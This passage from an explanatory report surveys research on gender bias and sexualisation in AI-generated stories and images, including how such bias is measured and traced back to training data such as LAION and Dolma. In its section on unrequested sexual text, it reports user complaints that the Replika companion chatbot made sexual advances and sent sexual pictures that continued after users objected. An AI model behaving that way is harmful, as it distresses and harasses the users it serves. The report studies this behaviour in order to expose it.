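| With a male first-person narrator | 22 | 0.144* | 0.186* |
| With a female first-person narrator | 9 | 0.095 | 0.069 |

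Overall, male characters were about 7 per cent more likely than female ones to be the agent when the text mentioned them. The researchers conclude that novels from a male perspective systematically objectify women, while novels from a female perspective show no significant objectification of either gender.

The results for agency fit that conclusion better than the results for appearance. Women's novels had a slightly higher average appearance bias than men's, but the difference wasn't significant because there were fewer novels by women and a few outliers strongly affected the average. The two measures correlated at only 0.10, so a novel's score on one is a poor predictor of its score on the other.

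### Classifiers and sentence embeddings

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), Sheng and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, complete openings such as "The man worked as" and "The woman worked as". In one pair, the man was a car salesman and the woman was a prostitute. The researchers labelled completions for "regard", or how good or bad a text makes a group look, and trained a classifier to predict the labels. They distinguished regard from sentiment because a cheerful sentence can still demean someone.

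A regard classifier might well miss the problem in the sentences about the mayors, because both are favourable, and "admired" could even give the woman the higher score. To detect objectification, researchers would need to train a classifier on examples that people had labelled for it.

Classifiers can also infer gender from descriptions that look neutral. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) found that readers associated 53 per cent of the tested physical attributes significantly more with one gender than with the others. The researchers then trained a model to predict these associations and used it to analyse characters in fiction. Removing names and pronouns therefore doesn't necessarily hide a character's gender from a classifier.

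Other researchers compare whole sentences with gender stereotypes. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) averaged the embeddings of about 1,000 sentences built from stereotypically male words such as "ambitious" and "assertive". They did the same for a similar number built from stereotypically female words such as "nurturing" and "graceful". A sentence's score is its closeness to the male average minus its closeness to the female one, and a story gets the score of its most extreme sentence.

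Six models wrote 23,400 short texts for this study, in the voice of working people in India. Texts by characters with traits such as narcissism scored as more stereotyped than texts by characters with socially desirable traits. As a check, three people compared 100 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair written with a personality description and the other without. They judged the text with a personality to be more stereotyped in 66 per cent of English pairs and 72 per cent of Hindi pairs. This supports the claim that personality affects stereotyping, but it doesn't show how often the people and the score agreed about the same pair.

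### A language model as judge

An auditor can ask a language model which of the two sentences focuses more on the mayor's looks, and the model can take "admired" into account as well as "dress". But models used as judges have their own biases. Some favour the text that comes first, and a judge may have learned the stereotypes it is supposed to detect, so that it might label "smoothed her dress" as vanity but "smoothed his tie" as composure.

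Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, dealt with the first problem by having the judge score each pair twice, once in each order. The judge gave a score from −3 to 3 for how much more of some quality the first text had than the second. They then calculated:

final score = ½ × (score in the original order − score in the reversed order)

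Suppose the woman's text really is 1 point warmer than the man's, but the judge always adds 1 point to whichever text comes first. The judge scores the difference as 2 when the woman's text comes first and 0 when it comes second. These average to 1, which is correct. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a gender stereotype, because that effect is the same in both orders.

### Who appears in generated stories

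Lucy and Bamman (2021) studied stories generated by GPT-3. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that the stories linked female characters with family, emotions and appearance, and male characters with politics, war and sports. When the prompt set a political theme, stories about men kept to it, while stories about women often drifted from it early on.

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found that later models over-represented women in stories about occupations, but the gender split between occupations still followed stereotypes. Ten models each wrote 75 stories about each of 106 occupations, and the stories averaged nearly 1,400 words. The researchers used the main character's name to determine gender, since a pronoun might refer to someone else and a first-person story may have no gendered pronoun for its narrator.

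Children's stories with no occupation in the prompt gave the opposite result. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, analysed 148,082 stories by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three versions of DeepSeek-R1. They counted names and other gendered words from a list of 14,255 and calculated:

gap = male share of the gendered words − female share

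When the prompt asked only for a simple story, four of the models had gaps between 0.39 and 0.47. GPT-4o's gap was 0.43, which means about 72 per cent of the gendered words were male. The smallest DeepSeek model used male and female words almost equally, but people and judge models rated its stories lowest for quality.

The researchers then added personality traits that psychologists have linked to gender stereotypes. With GPT-4o, a single stereotypically feminine trait lowered the gap by 0.21 on average, and a masculine one raised it by 0.10. Male words therefore remained in the majority even in the stories with feminine traits. The measure covers the whole story, so it can't show which character was caring or aggressive. (Other researchers have tried to reduce bias in stories with the help of models' own explanations.)

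Female characters can be largely missing from animal stories written by AI models. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere. They varied the animal and the place and collected 23,800 continuations. They identified the main animal's pronouns with a coreference program, which determines whom each pronoun refers to. Its output closely matched the researchers' own labels on 200 stories.

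For the human comparison, 1,327 readers of a data journalism site completed a nearly identical story set at a river. The table gives the percentage of stories in each category.

| Who wrote the stories | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral pronoun or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |
| Six models, river | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% |
| Six models, all settings | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% |
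| GPT-5.1, all settings | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all settings | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% |

Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a feminine character. That figure compares the models' stories from all four settings with people's stories from one. For river stories alone, the difference is about fivefold. Among the river stories that gave the animal a gender, 8 per cent of the models' animals were feminine, compared with 25 per cent of people's.

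In the river stories, the models also wrote masculine animals somewhat less often than people did, so most of the missing female animals were replaced by "it" or by no pronoun at all. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers encourage neutral language to avoid bias, but they didn't test this, and "it" is also ordinary English for an animal. A check only for a surplus of masculine characters would have rated the models as fairer than people in these stories.

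Studies that compare only women and men also miss differences in how models describe sexual and gender minorities. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, tested three models in August 2024 and found that they portrayed bisexual and non-binary people more negatively and emphasised hardship.

### Bedtime stories for a daughter or a son

In *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues studied how bedtime stories written by AI models change when only the listener's gender changes. They had 16 models write short stories for a daughter or a son, and also varied the storyteller and the family's country of origin. They kept 62,873 stories.

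The researchers counted words for agency (such as competence and assertiveness) and communion (warmth and relationships). Stories for sons had 8.5 per cent more agency words and 6.7 per cent fewer communion words, so their ratio of agency to communion words was about 16 per cent higher. The ratio was higher for sons in all 15 models that had enough stories to analyse, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. When the researchers combined the models, stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words for all 35 countries.

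Career words were more than twice as common in stories for sons. This percentage is the largest and the least reliable, because the list had only eight career words and they occurred 320 times in the whole collection.

Three people compared 50 pairs of stories to test whether readers would notice the differences. The table shows how well the word counts predicted their ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

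| Theme | Difference in word rate, stories for sons | Correlation between word counts and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Communion | −6.7% | 0.67 |
| Agency | +8.5% | 0.25 |
| Family | −3.7% | 0.12 |
| Ability | +13.0% | 0.04 |

Only the correlation for communion was clearly above zero. The readers agreed with one another fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 to 0.80 on these four themes), so careless ratings alone don't explain the poor match. A judge model from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generation also matched the human ratings poorly, with a kappa between 0.18 and 0.36.

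The study is therefore strong evidence that models choose different words for daughters and sons, but much weaker evidence that the heroes of sons' stories do more, partly because the word counts covered every character and the hero of a daughter's story may be a boy. Muthukumarana and colleagues likewise treat their large-scale results as differences in language, not as direct measures of what the characters do.

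### Persuasive messages to women and men

Pauli and colleagues used their judge to compare messages for women and men. They had GPT-4.1 write 150 requests for persuasive messages, such as one asking a colleague to swap lunch shifts, and 150 for political arguments. Each request had one version for a woman and one for a man. Thirteen models wrote the messages, but GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 refused so many of the argument requests that the researchers excluded them from the comparison of arguments.

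GPT-4o judged each pair on 19 qualities. Across the models, messages for women tended to be more affectionate, polite and emotional, and focused more on the relationship. Messages for men were more direct and relied more on logic and practical goals. For example, when Llama 3.3 wrote to a brother about learning a language together, it called the idea a "game-changer" for their careers, but when it wrote to a sister, it said they would spend quality time together.

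GPT-5's messages differed significantly more by gender than those of the older GPT-4.1. GPT-5 mini, the only model the researchers tested in other languages, showed much the same pattern in 15 of them.

The researchers checked the judge more thoroughly than most studies do, using Llama 3.3's texts. A second judge from another company, Qwen2.5, produced a similar pattern across the 19 qualities (correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments). When the researchers replaced words such as "woman" and "man" with neutral ones, the original judge's results hardly changed (correlations of about 0.99), so it wasn't simply reacting to those words, although other details in a text can still suggest gender.

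Human annotators also chose the messages for women as warmer and those for men as more assertive. This is the best support for the main finding, because a person and a model are less likely to make the same errors than two models are. It doesn't validate each of the 19 qualities separately, because the annotators answered simpler questions that combined several of them.

The wording of the requests is a reason for caution. People seldom write "my female coworker" when they ask for help with a lunch shift, and mentioning gender so explicitly may encourage a model to use it. A name or a word such as "sister" would indicate gender more naturally.

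### Why short tests don't predict long texts

Many standard bias tests are much shorter than any of these tasks, and might just ask a model to choose between a stereotyped and an unstereotyped ending to a sentence. According to Muthukumarana and colleagues, Lum and colleagues (2025) found no significant correlation between standard bias scores and results from realistic tasks such as writing bedtime stories. A model that scores well on a standard test may therefore still write biased stories.

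A model's results on short tests are likely to differ from its behaviour in stories. A short test usually presents one decision with an obvious stereotype, while a story involves hundreds of decisions about who appears, what they do and what the narrator describes. A model can handle one kind of decision well and another badly. The occupation stories, for example, included many women but still followed stereotypes about their jobs.

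Poor measurement could also explain part of the result, because random error in either score weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't random error. If the true correlation between two scores is 0.6 and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the observed correlation will be only about 0.23. With few models, a correlation that small could easily fail to reach significance. The long-form scores can also have serious problems, as the weak match between word counts and human ratings in the bedtime stories shows.

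So the lack of a correlation doesn't prove that short tests and long texts have nothing in common. Either way, an auditor who wants to know how a model portrays women in fiction should test it on fiction and have people read a sample.

### Requests for sexual text

Models can treat women and men differently when users ask for sexual content. In *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (2024), Balestri sent ChatGPT-4o matched requests about women and men, 30 times each, worded to discourage refusal. The model complied with 55.8 per cent of the requests about men and 6.7 per cent of those about women.

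Those averages include one violent request for each gender. For the sexual requests alone, the rates were about 48 and 9 per cent. Balestri (2025), in *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models*, ran the same test on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and got about 60 and 29 per cent, a gap of 31 points compared with 39 for ChatGPT-4o.

These figures depend heavily on a few requests, because there were only three sexual ones for each gender. One pair concerned a part of the body that many people consider more sexual on a woman, and it accounted for about two-thirds of ChatGPT-4o's gap. With Gemini, that pair had almost no gap, but another had a gap of 70 points.

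Stricter refusals of sexual requests about women can mislead an auditor who counts sexual passages in a model's output. If the model refuses most of these requests, the count may suggest that it rarely sexualises women, even if it often does so in ordinary stories. The refusals themselves aren't sexualisation, and they may be an attempt to prevent it.

Logs of real conversations are as hard to interpret as counts from live image services, because many users ask for sexual text. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied more than 500,000 English conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved fiction. Users were drawn especially to fan fiction and erotica, and a relatively small group of heavy users dominated.

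Demand looks similar in role play. On Character.AI, users create characters for others to chat with. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, analysed 2,468 character descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts. The intimate characters were mostly masculine, and many descriptions gave the character power over the user. Some users complained that characters became too sexual, and many others complained that they weren't sexual enough. The descriptions show what their creators wanted but not how the characters behaved in conversation.

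### Sexual text that nobody asked for

The most direct evidence of unrequested sexual behaviour comes from complaints about Replika, a companion chatbot. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) searched 35,105 negative Google Play Store reviews from 2017 to 2023 and found 800 complaints of unwanted sexual behaviour, about 2.3 per cent. Users described unwanted sexual pictures and advances that continued after they objected. In about 12 per cent of the 800 complaints, users described the behaviour as a marketing ploy.

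GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, first searched the reviews and flagged 1,040. People then read all of these and rejected 240, or 23 per cent. They didn't read the tens of thousands that the model didn't flag, so they could have missed some complaints.

The reviews show that the problem was real and that some users found it distressing. They can't show how often it happened, because most users don't write reviews and the study looked only at negative ones. They are also poor evidence about gender bias, because app reviews don't usually state the writer's gender.

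*AI Will Always Love You* (2025) compared genders by varying the companion's gender, not the user's. Male companions responded with anger more often, while female and gender-neutral ones more often expressed hurt or distress. Some results went against stereotype; for example, users' views influenced male companions more than female ones. The study is evidence of gender bias in companion chat, but not of sexualisation.

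There is therefore little evidence on unrequested sexualisation in text, and much less than for images. None of these studies measured how often current models sexualise women and men in fiction when the request contains nothing sexual. A simple way to measure this, suggested by the mayor example, would be to request thousands of ordinary stories in counterfactual pairs and have people mark every passage that presents a character sexually, using the same codebook for women and men.

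## What the training data contain, and how well they predict a model's bias

If an image generator keeps drawing women engineers in low-cut tops, it is reasonable to suspect the pictures it learned from, because training pushes a model to reproduce patterns in its data. The weakest evidence for this is an audit showing that the data contain the pattern. That proves little on its own, because a collection of billions of web pictures contains almost every pattern somewhere. A correlation between bias in the data and bias in the model is stronger evidence. For example, the jobs with the fewest women in the training pictures might also be the jobs with the fewest women in the generated ones. The strongest evidence comes from changing only the data, retraining the model, and finding that the output changes too.

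### Sexual and hateful captions in LAION

No one can look through 400 million pictures, so auditors search the captions, run classifiers over a sample, or count which words occur with which gender. Searching takes the least effort, and Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, used it on LAION-400M soon after the dataset's release. They started with a public search page and found that even harmless words linked to women, such as "aunty" and the Spanish "abuela" (grandmother), returned pornographic pictures. The page used CLIP to match words with pictures, so CLIP's own bias might have caused these results. To check, they searched the captions directly for three words and counted how often the caption or the web address also contained one of seven mostly sexual terms.

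| Word in the caption | Matching pictures | Share with a listed term | Share of those that the dataset's own flag marked NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% | 1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 9% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 10% |

Birhane and her colleagues concluded that the dataset's flag was unreliable. But they may have overcounted sexual material, because their word list included "hot" and "adult". If the program matched parts of words, it would also have counted "photo" and "hotel". The audit is good evidence that LAION-400M held a lot of sexual material about women, but it doesn't measure a gender gap because it has no comparable figures for words about men.

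Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, used a classifier to test whether a bigger dataset was a cleaner one. They compared 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M with 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The classifier, which its makers had trained to detect misogyny and racism, gave each caption a probability of being hateful, and the researchers calculated:

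hate content rate = 100 × captions scoring above 0.5 / all captions in the sample

The estimated rate of hateful captions was 0.298 per cent in the smaller dataset and 0.344 per cent in the larger one. That is a rise of 15 per cent, or about 46 more hateful captions in every 100,000. The researchers give a more cautious figure of about 12 per cent, which compares the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the margin for the larger one.

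LAION's makers kept a picture only if its CLIP similarity to its caption was high enough, and they lowered the minimum from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues mention this change as a possible explanation, so size itself may not be the cause.

They also found that filtering images by their visual content misses some hateful captions. About 6 per cent of the pictures that LAION's NSFW classifier scored as unsafe had hateful captions, compared with 0.24 per cent of the rest. But far more pictures were rated safe, and some of these inoffensive images had captions about sexual violence against women.

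LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023 because of a report by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). Thiel had found 1,008 links to known or likely child sexual abuse material. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion image-text pairs. LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations, though many of those links were probably dead.

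The stricter of the two new versions also leaves out most pictures that a classifier scored as likely NSFW. That and the other safety filtering removed about 3 per cent of the original dataset. The cleaning doesn't change models already trained on the old version, and it doesn't target ordinary gender associations, such as which jobs appear with women.

### How caption counts become an association

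Suppose a training set has 2,000 captioned pictures, each showing one person, and 400 of the captions contain the word "posing". The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Caption has "posing" | Caption lacks "posing" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of women | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Pictures of men | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If gender made no difference, 200 of the "posing" captions would belong to women. A common measure of association, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares the actual count with this expected one:

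PMI = log(actual count / count expected by chance)

Here it is log(300/200), or 0.41, for women and log(100/200), or −0.69, for men. A value of zero would mean no association.

These counts affect a model's behaviour through each training example. CLIP's training moves each picture closer to its own caption, so it moves pictures of women toward the word "posing" three times as often as it does pictures of men. Similarly, if pictures captioned "woman" show someone posing more often than pictures captioned "man", a diffusion model trained on them learns to shift its predictions toward a pose when the prompt includes "woman".

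The association can then affect prompts that the data hardly cover. Suppose only five captions mention a woman engineer, and none of them contains "posing". The model still relies on what it learned from the other 995 pictures of women when it draws a woman engineer. An auditor who searched the captions only for women engineers would find nothing wrong, even though the data had produced the bias.

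### How closely models follow the counts

To test how well such counts predict a model's bias, researchers need to know the gender of the people in each picture, which many captions don't mention. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the 91 per cent of the dataset that was still online when they collected it. One program drew a box around every person it detected. The researchers discarded boxes too small to judge gender reliably, which left about 200 million. A second program labelled the perceived gender of the person in each box. Two people then checked 648 pictures and found that the second program had never confused a woman with a man, although it sometimes assigned a gender when they considered the picture unclear.

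About 42 per cent of the boxes showed men and 35 per cent showed women. The rest were unclear or contained people of different genders. In some ways, the data portrayed men less favourably than women. Men appeared with crime-related words 57 per cent more often than expected from their overall share, and captions for pictures of women were less often negative.

The researchers then took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions containing it, kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They compared this share with the word's gender association in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, they calculated the share of women in pictures generated from each word.

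| Model | How the researchers measured its bias | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Association with LAION-400M photographs | 0.71 |
| CLIP | Association with two other sets of photographs | 0.57 and 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Share of women in generated pictures | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Share of women in generated pictures | 0.63 |

R² is the share of the variation between words that a straight line through the data can account for. An R² of 0.64 corresponds to a correlation of 0.80, which is high for a prediction based only on counting. Using curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three percentage points. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that part of the unexplained variation comes from indirect associations, in which a word may rarely appear with women but often appear with other words that do.

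The abstract says that the counts predict 60 to 70 per cent of the models' gender bias, which is easy to misread. The figure describes how well the counts predict differences between words, not how much bias there is. If Stable Diffusion drew 20 percentage points fewer women for every word than the data contained, R² would be unchanged. (Whether models exaggerate the imbalance in their data is a separate question.)

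A dataset can predict a model's bias well even if the model wasn't trained on it, so a correlation between the two doesn't prove that the dataset caused the bias. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, but counts from LAION-400M predicted its bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. The two datasets probably have similar patterns because both come from the web.

The study measured who appears with each word but not how they are dressed or posed, so it leaves open whether the pornography in LAION explains why Stable Diffusion sexualises women.

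### Comparing 131 vision-language models

Another approach is to compare models trained on different datasets. Ghate and colleagues, whose tests of 131 CLIP models came up earlier, covered 26 datasets and 55 architectures. The models had between 102 million and 5 billion parameters, and the datasets had between 12 million and 5 billion pairs. The 26 tests of links with pleasant things gave 3,406 values of the effect size d. The researchers then fitted a regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others constant:

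d = baseline + dataset + architecture + a × log(parameters) + b × log(dataset size) + adjustments for the type of test + error

This regression produced the earlier finding that only the choice of dataset had a significant effect. The researchers compared each dataset with CC12M, a set of 12 million pairs that they expected to produce the least bias, partly because its makers had replaced people's names with a general word for a person. Compared with models trained on CC12M, d was 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION data and 0.35 higher for those trained on OpenAI's undisclosed CLIP data. The largest difference was 0.61, slightly more than a medium effect, for models trained on DFN, a family of datasets for which a neural network selects the pairs that seem most useful for training.

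Dataset size had no significant effect on the strength of the model's associations, which gives some reason to worry less about scale. A larger dataset may contain a slightly higher share of hateful captions without making those associations stronger.

Ghate and colleagues also conclude that filtering data for quality tends to increase bias, since DFN and other heavily filtered datasets had high coefficients, but this is doubtful for gender. The regression estimated one average effect per dataset across all 26 tests, including some that compared flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. Those tests measure whether a model shares people's tastes, such as preferring flowers to insects, which isn't unfair to anyone.

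In the study, models that did better on 35 image tasks also had stronger flower and instrument associations, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. On two of the four types of gender test, the correlation was negative (−0.51 and −0.27), meaning that better models linked pleasant things less with women, relative to men. Filtering for quality may therefore raise the average d mainly by producing more capable models. Separate estimates of dataset effects for the gender tests would settle this.

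The comparison of the 131 models is also observational. Different laboratories trained many of them, and the choice of dataset may have been correlated with other choices that the regression didn't include.

### Text models with public training data

The same tests are possible for text because a few developers publish their training data. OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is the most useful example. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, retrieved 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the collection behind the first OLMo. They counted the female and male words in sentences that mentioned the occupation:

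female share = female words / (female words + male words)

Only 28 of the 220 occupations had a female share above 50 per cent. "Homemaker" had the highest, at 85 per cent. On average, construction jobs were 37 percentage points from an even split, while healthcare support jobs were 1 point from it.

The researchers then had three versions of OLMo complete or answer neutral prompts about each occupation, such as one about what the person does on a typical day, and collected over 3 million responses. Before instruction training, the gender balance in the model's responses correlated strongly with the balance in the training data. Instruction training made women more common in the responses, but the stereotyped differences between jobs remained.

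Counting words in a sentence is a rough method, since it treats "The nurse helped him up" as a mention of a male nurse. Such errors would normally weaken the correlation, so they make the strong result more convincing.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined when the association forms. They tested saved copies of OLMo 2 and another open model, Pythia, from different points in training, using pairs of sentences in which only one fits a stereotype. For each pair, they used PMI to calculate which sentence the training text favoured, then checked whether the model favoured the same one. There was no correlation before training began, but by step 2,000 the correlation was significant, and it then stayed fairly stable. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, bias rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of the initial training on general text, when the model was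 also learning to predict ordinary language. This fits the idea that it learns stereotypes in the same way as other word patterns.

Word counts in the training data can also be poor predictors of a model's bias. For *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify. After supervised fine-tuning, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high as before, an increase that would turn an even split into 70 per cent women. Yet in the 2.1 million examples used for the fine-tuning, female words outnumbered male ones by just 7.7 per cent. Most of the 15 occupations in the study appeared mainly with men in those examples, so the occupation counts would have predicted a shift towards men.

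The prompts may account for some of the increase, because the original model got the start of a first-person description to continue, while the later versions got instructions. But the odds kept rising over the two later training stages, to 3.14 times the original level, even though the versions compared there all got the same kind of prompt. Something other than simple word frequency must have caused that part of the rise, and an auditor who had only the fine-tuning data would have missed it.

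### Experiments that change the data

Fewer findings reach the strongest level of evidence, because it requires training at least two models that differ only in their data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes one such comparison, which OpenAI ran while preparing its 2022 image generator. The company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from the training data, then trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data.

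The filtered model produced less explicit content when prompts requested it, but it also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered one generated almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent. OpenAI suggests two reasons: the data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased against pictures of women.

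The company then gave the remaining pictures different weights, so that kinds of picture the filter had depleted counted for more in training. A classifier estimated how likely each picture was to come from the unfiltered data rather than the filtered data:

weight = probability of unfiltered / probability of filtered

A picture with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 got a weight of 4, so it counted as if it appeared four times. Weighting brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" to within about 1 per cent of their original values. After further training on the weighted data, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed the bias.

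Undoing the change in the data largely undid the change in who appeared in the pictures, which is strong evidence that the data caused it. However, OpenAI published no counts of the generated pictures, which weakens this evidence. The company later reported in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* that loosening the filters for sexual content similarly reduced the model's bias against drawing women.

*CLIP the Bias* (2024) trained more than 150 models on balanced and unbalanced data. Balancing the data generally reduced the models' bias and had mixed effects on their quality, but it wasn't enough to make them behave fairly when people used them for other tasks.

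Yahia and colleagues compared 25 language models trained in the same way on different mixtures of data. The bias score was the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped version, so 50 per cent meant no preference. Removing Reddit posts from one mixture brought the gender scores closer to 50 per cent on both benchmarks, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two, so it did not consistently reduce bias.

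Filtering for quality had no consistent effect. Keeping only the top 10 per cent of documents, as rated by a quality classifier, raised the score on one benchmark by 3.70 points for one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. Chance could explain part of this. Across ten models that differed only in their random seeds, scores on that benchmark had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, so two such models would typically differ by about 1.7 points. The drop is therefore about the size of ordinary noise, and the rise is about twice that. The seed results come from smaller models, so the comparison is approximate, but it is a reason to repeat the Reddit experiment with several seeds.

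The experiments therefore show that training data can change how often women appear and how strongly a model favours stereotypes. They don't show whether it affects unrequested sexualisation. OpenAI reported a drop in explicit content, but only for prompts that requested it. The earlier comparison between Stable Diffusion and F-Lite, the generator trained only on safe-for-work pictures, is also weak evidence because the two differ in more than their data.

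### Tracing one picture to its sources

If the training set is large, the user may be unable to find the particular photographs behind the engineer's portrait. According to WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, a 2026 press release, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a way to remove chosen training examples from an image model. They found that the link between particular training pictures and a generated one weakened as the dataset grew, even when they considered all of an artist's work together.

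This is consistent with the success of word counts, because a bias can come from the training data without coming from any identifiable picture. In the invented table, deleting any one of the 300 pictures of women with "posing" in the caption would change almost nothing, but deleting 200 of them would remove the imbalance.

### Why undisclosed data block the test

Outsiders can't properly run any of these tests on most commercial models. LAION lists OpenAI's GPT and DALL-E, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among the models whose training data are not public. The training data for Llama and Gemma are not public either, although people can download the models themselves. An outsider can measure the bias in what these models produce but can't count the words in the training data, compare those counts with the output, or train a second copy on altered data.

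When a model's training data are hidden, researchers can study public web data instead, as they did with LAION-400M for Stable Diffusion. This works only if the two datasets are similar, and filtering can make them differ. OpenAI's filters, for example, changed how often "woman" appeared in the captions. Outsiders wouldn't know about such a change unless the company disclosed it. Developers can run the experiments themselves, as OpenAI did with GLIDE, but Birhane and colleagues argue that such self-audits are less credible than independent ones.

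## What changes between the data and the output

Word counts in LAION predict fairly well which jobs Stable Diffusion draws with few women, but they don't show whether the share of women is even smaller in its output than in the training pictures. Any such drop could come from the network, the settings used to turn its predictions into a picture, or filtering and later tuning. There could also be no real drop if the output was compared with the wrong part of the data.

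### Measuring bias amplification

Bias amplification means that a gender imbalance in the output is larger than the imbalance in comparable training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured it for each occupation with this formula:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Amplification is |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is their percentage in the training pictures. Each term is the distance from an even split. In the researchers' main example, women made up 25 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures and 10 per cent in the generated ones, so the amplification is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points. A negative result would mean that the model had reduced the imbalance.

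The formula doesn't work for an occupation whose majority gender differs between the data and the output. One that went from 40 to 60 per cent women would score zero despite the considerable change in its pictures, so Seshadri and colleagues left such occupations out.

Other researchers compare generated pictures with employment statistics. This shows whether the pictures match the actual workforce, but a mismatch could come from either the training data or the model.

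### Matching the captions to the prompts

Training pushes a model to match its data, so it is odd for a model to exaggerate the gender imbalance in that data. "The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation" examined this for 62 occupations, using four short prompts for each, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". It compared 500 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images per prompt with 500 random training images whose captions mentioned the occupation, using CLIP to classify the gender of each face. The average amplification was 12.57 percentage points, and version 1.5 gave a similar result.

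However, about 60 per cent of the captions stated the person's gender, which the prompts did not. Web authors seem to state it more often when it is unexpected. Among training pictures of mechanics, 68 per cent of those showing women had a gender word in the caption, compared with 30 per cent of those showing men. A prompt with only the word "engineer" resembles the captions without gender words, and women made up 10 per cent of the engineers in the pictures with those captions. The model drew the same share, so the 15 points of amplification disappear. In the earlier version of the paper, by Seshadri and colleagues (2023), women made up 40 per cent of the engineers whose captions did state gender.

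Captions and prompts also differed in meaning. Captions containing "president" often referred to the head of a company or a sports body, while the model drew heads of state. The researchers therefore searched for the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt. The table shows how the average changed as the comparison became fairer.

| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification |
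|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Those closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Closest in wording and without gender words | 4.35 points |

Finally, they eliminated the mismatch by using the training captions themselves as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure is low partly because many captions state the gender, and the model then drew that gender 98 per cent of the time, which left almost no room for amplification. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures are significantly above zero. Paraphrased captions gave similar results, so the model wasn't just reproducing pictures it had memorised.

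The study is strong evidence that most of the original 12.57 points came from comparing different kinds of text. But users do type short prompts, and when they ask for engineers, only one in ten is a woman.

The wording of the prompt also matters more than the averages suggest. Women made up 9 per cent of the pictures for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and 65 per cent for "A photo of an attorney at work". Even after the fairest matching of captions to the four prompts, amplification was 8.72 points for the portrait prompt and 1.11 for the face prompt. An auditor who used a single prompt could have concluded that Stable Diffusion amplifies bias considerably or hardly at all, depending on which prompt they chose.

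### Occupations that become more balanced

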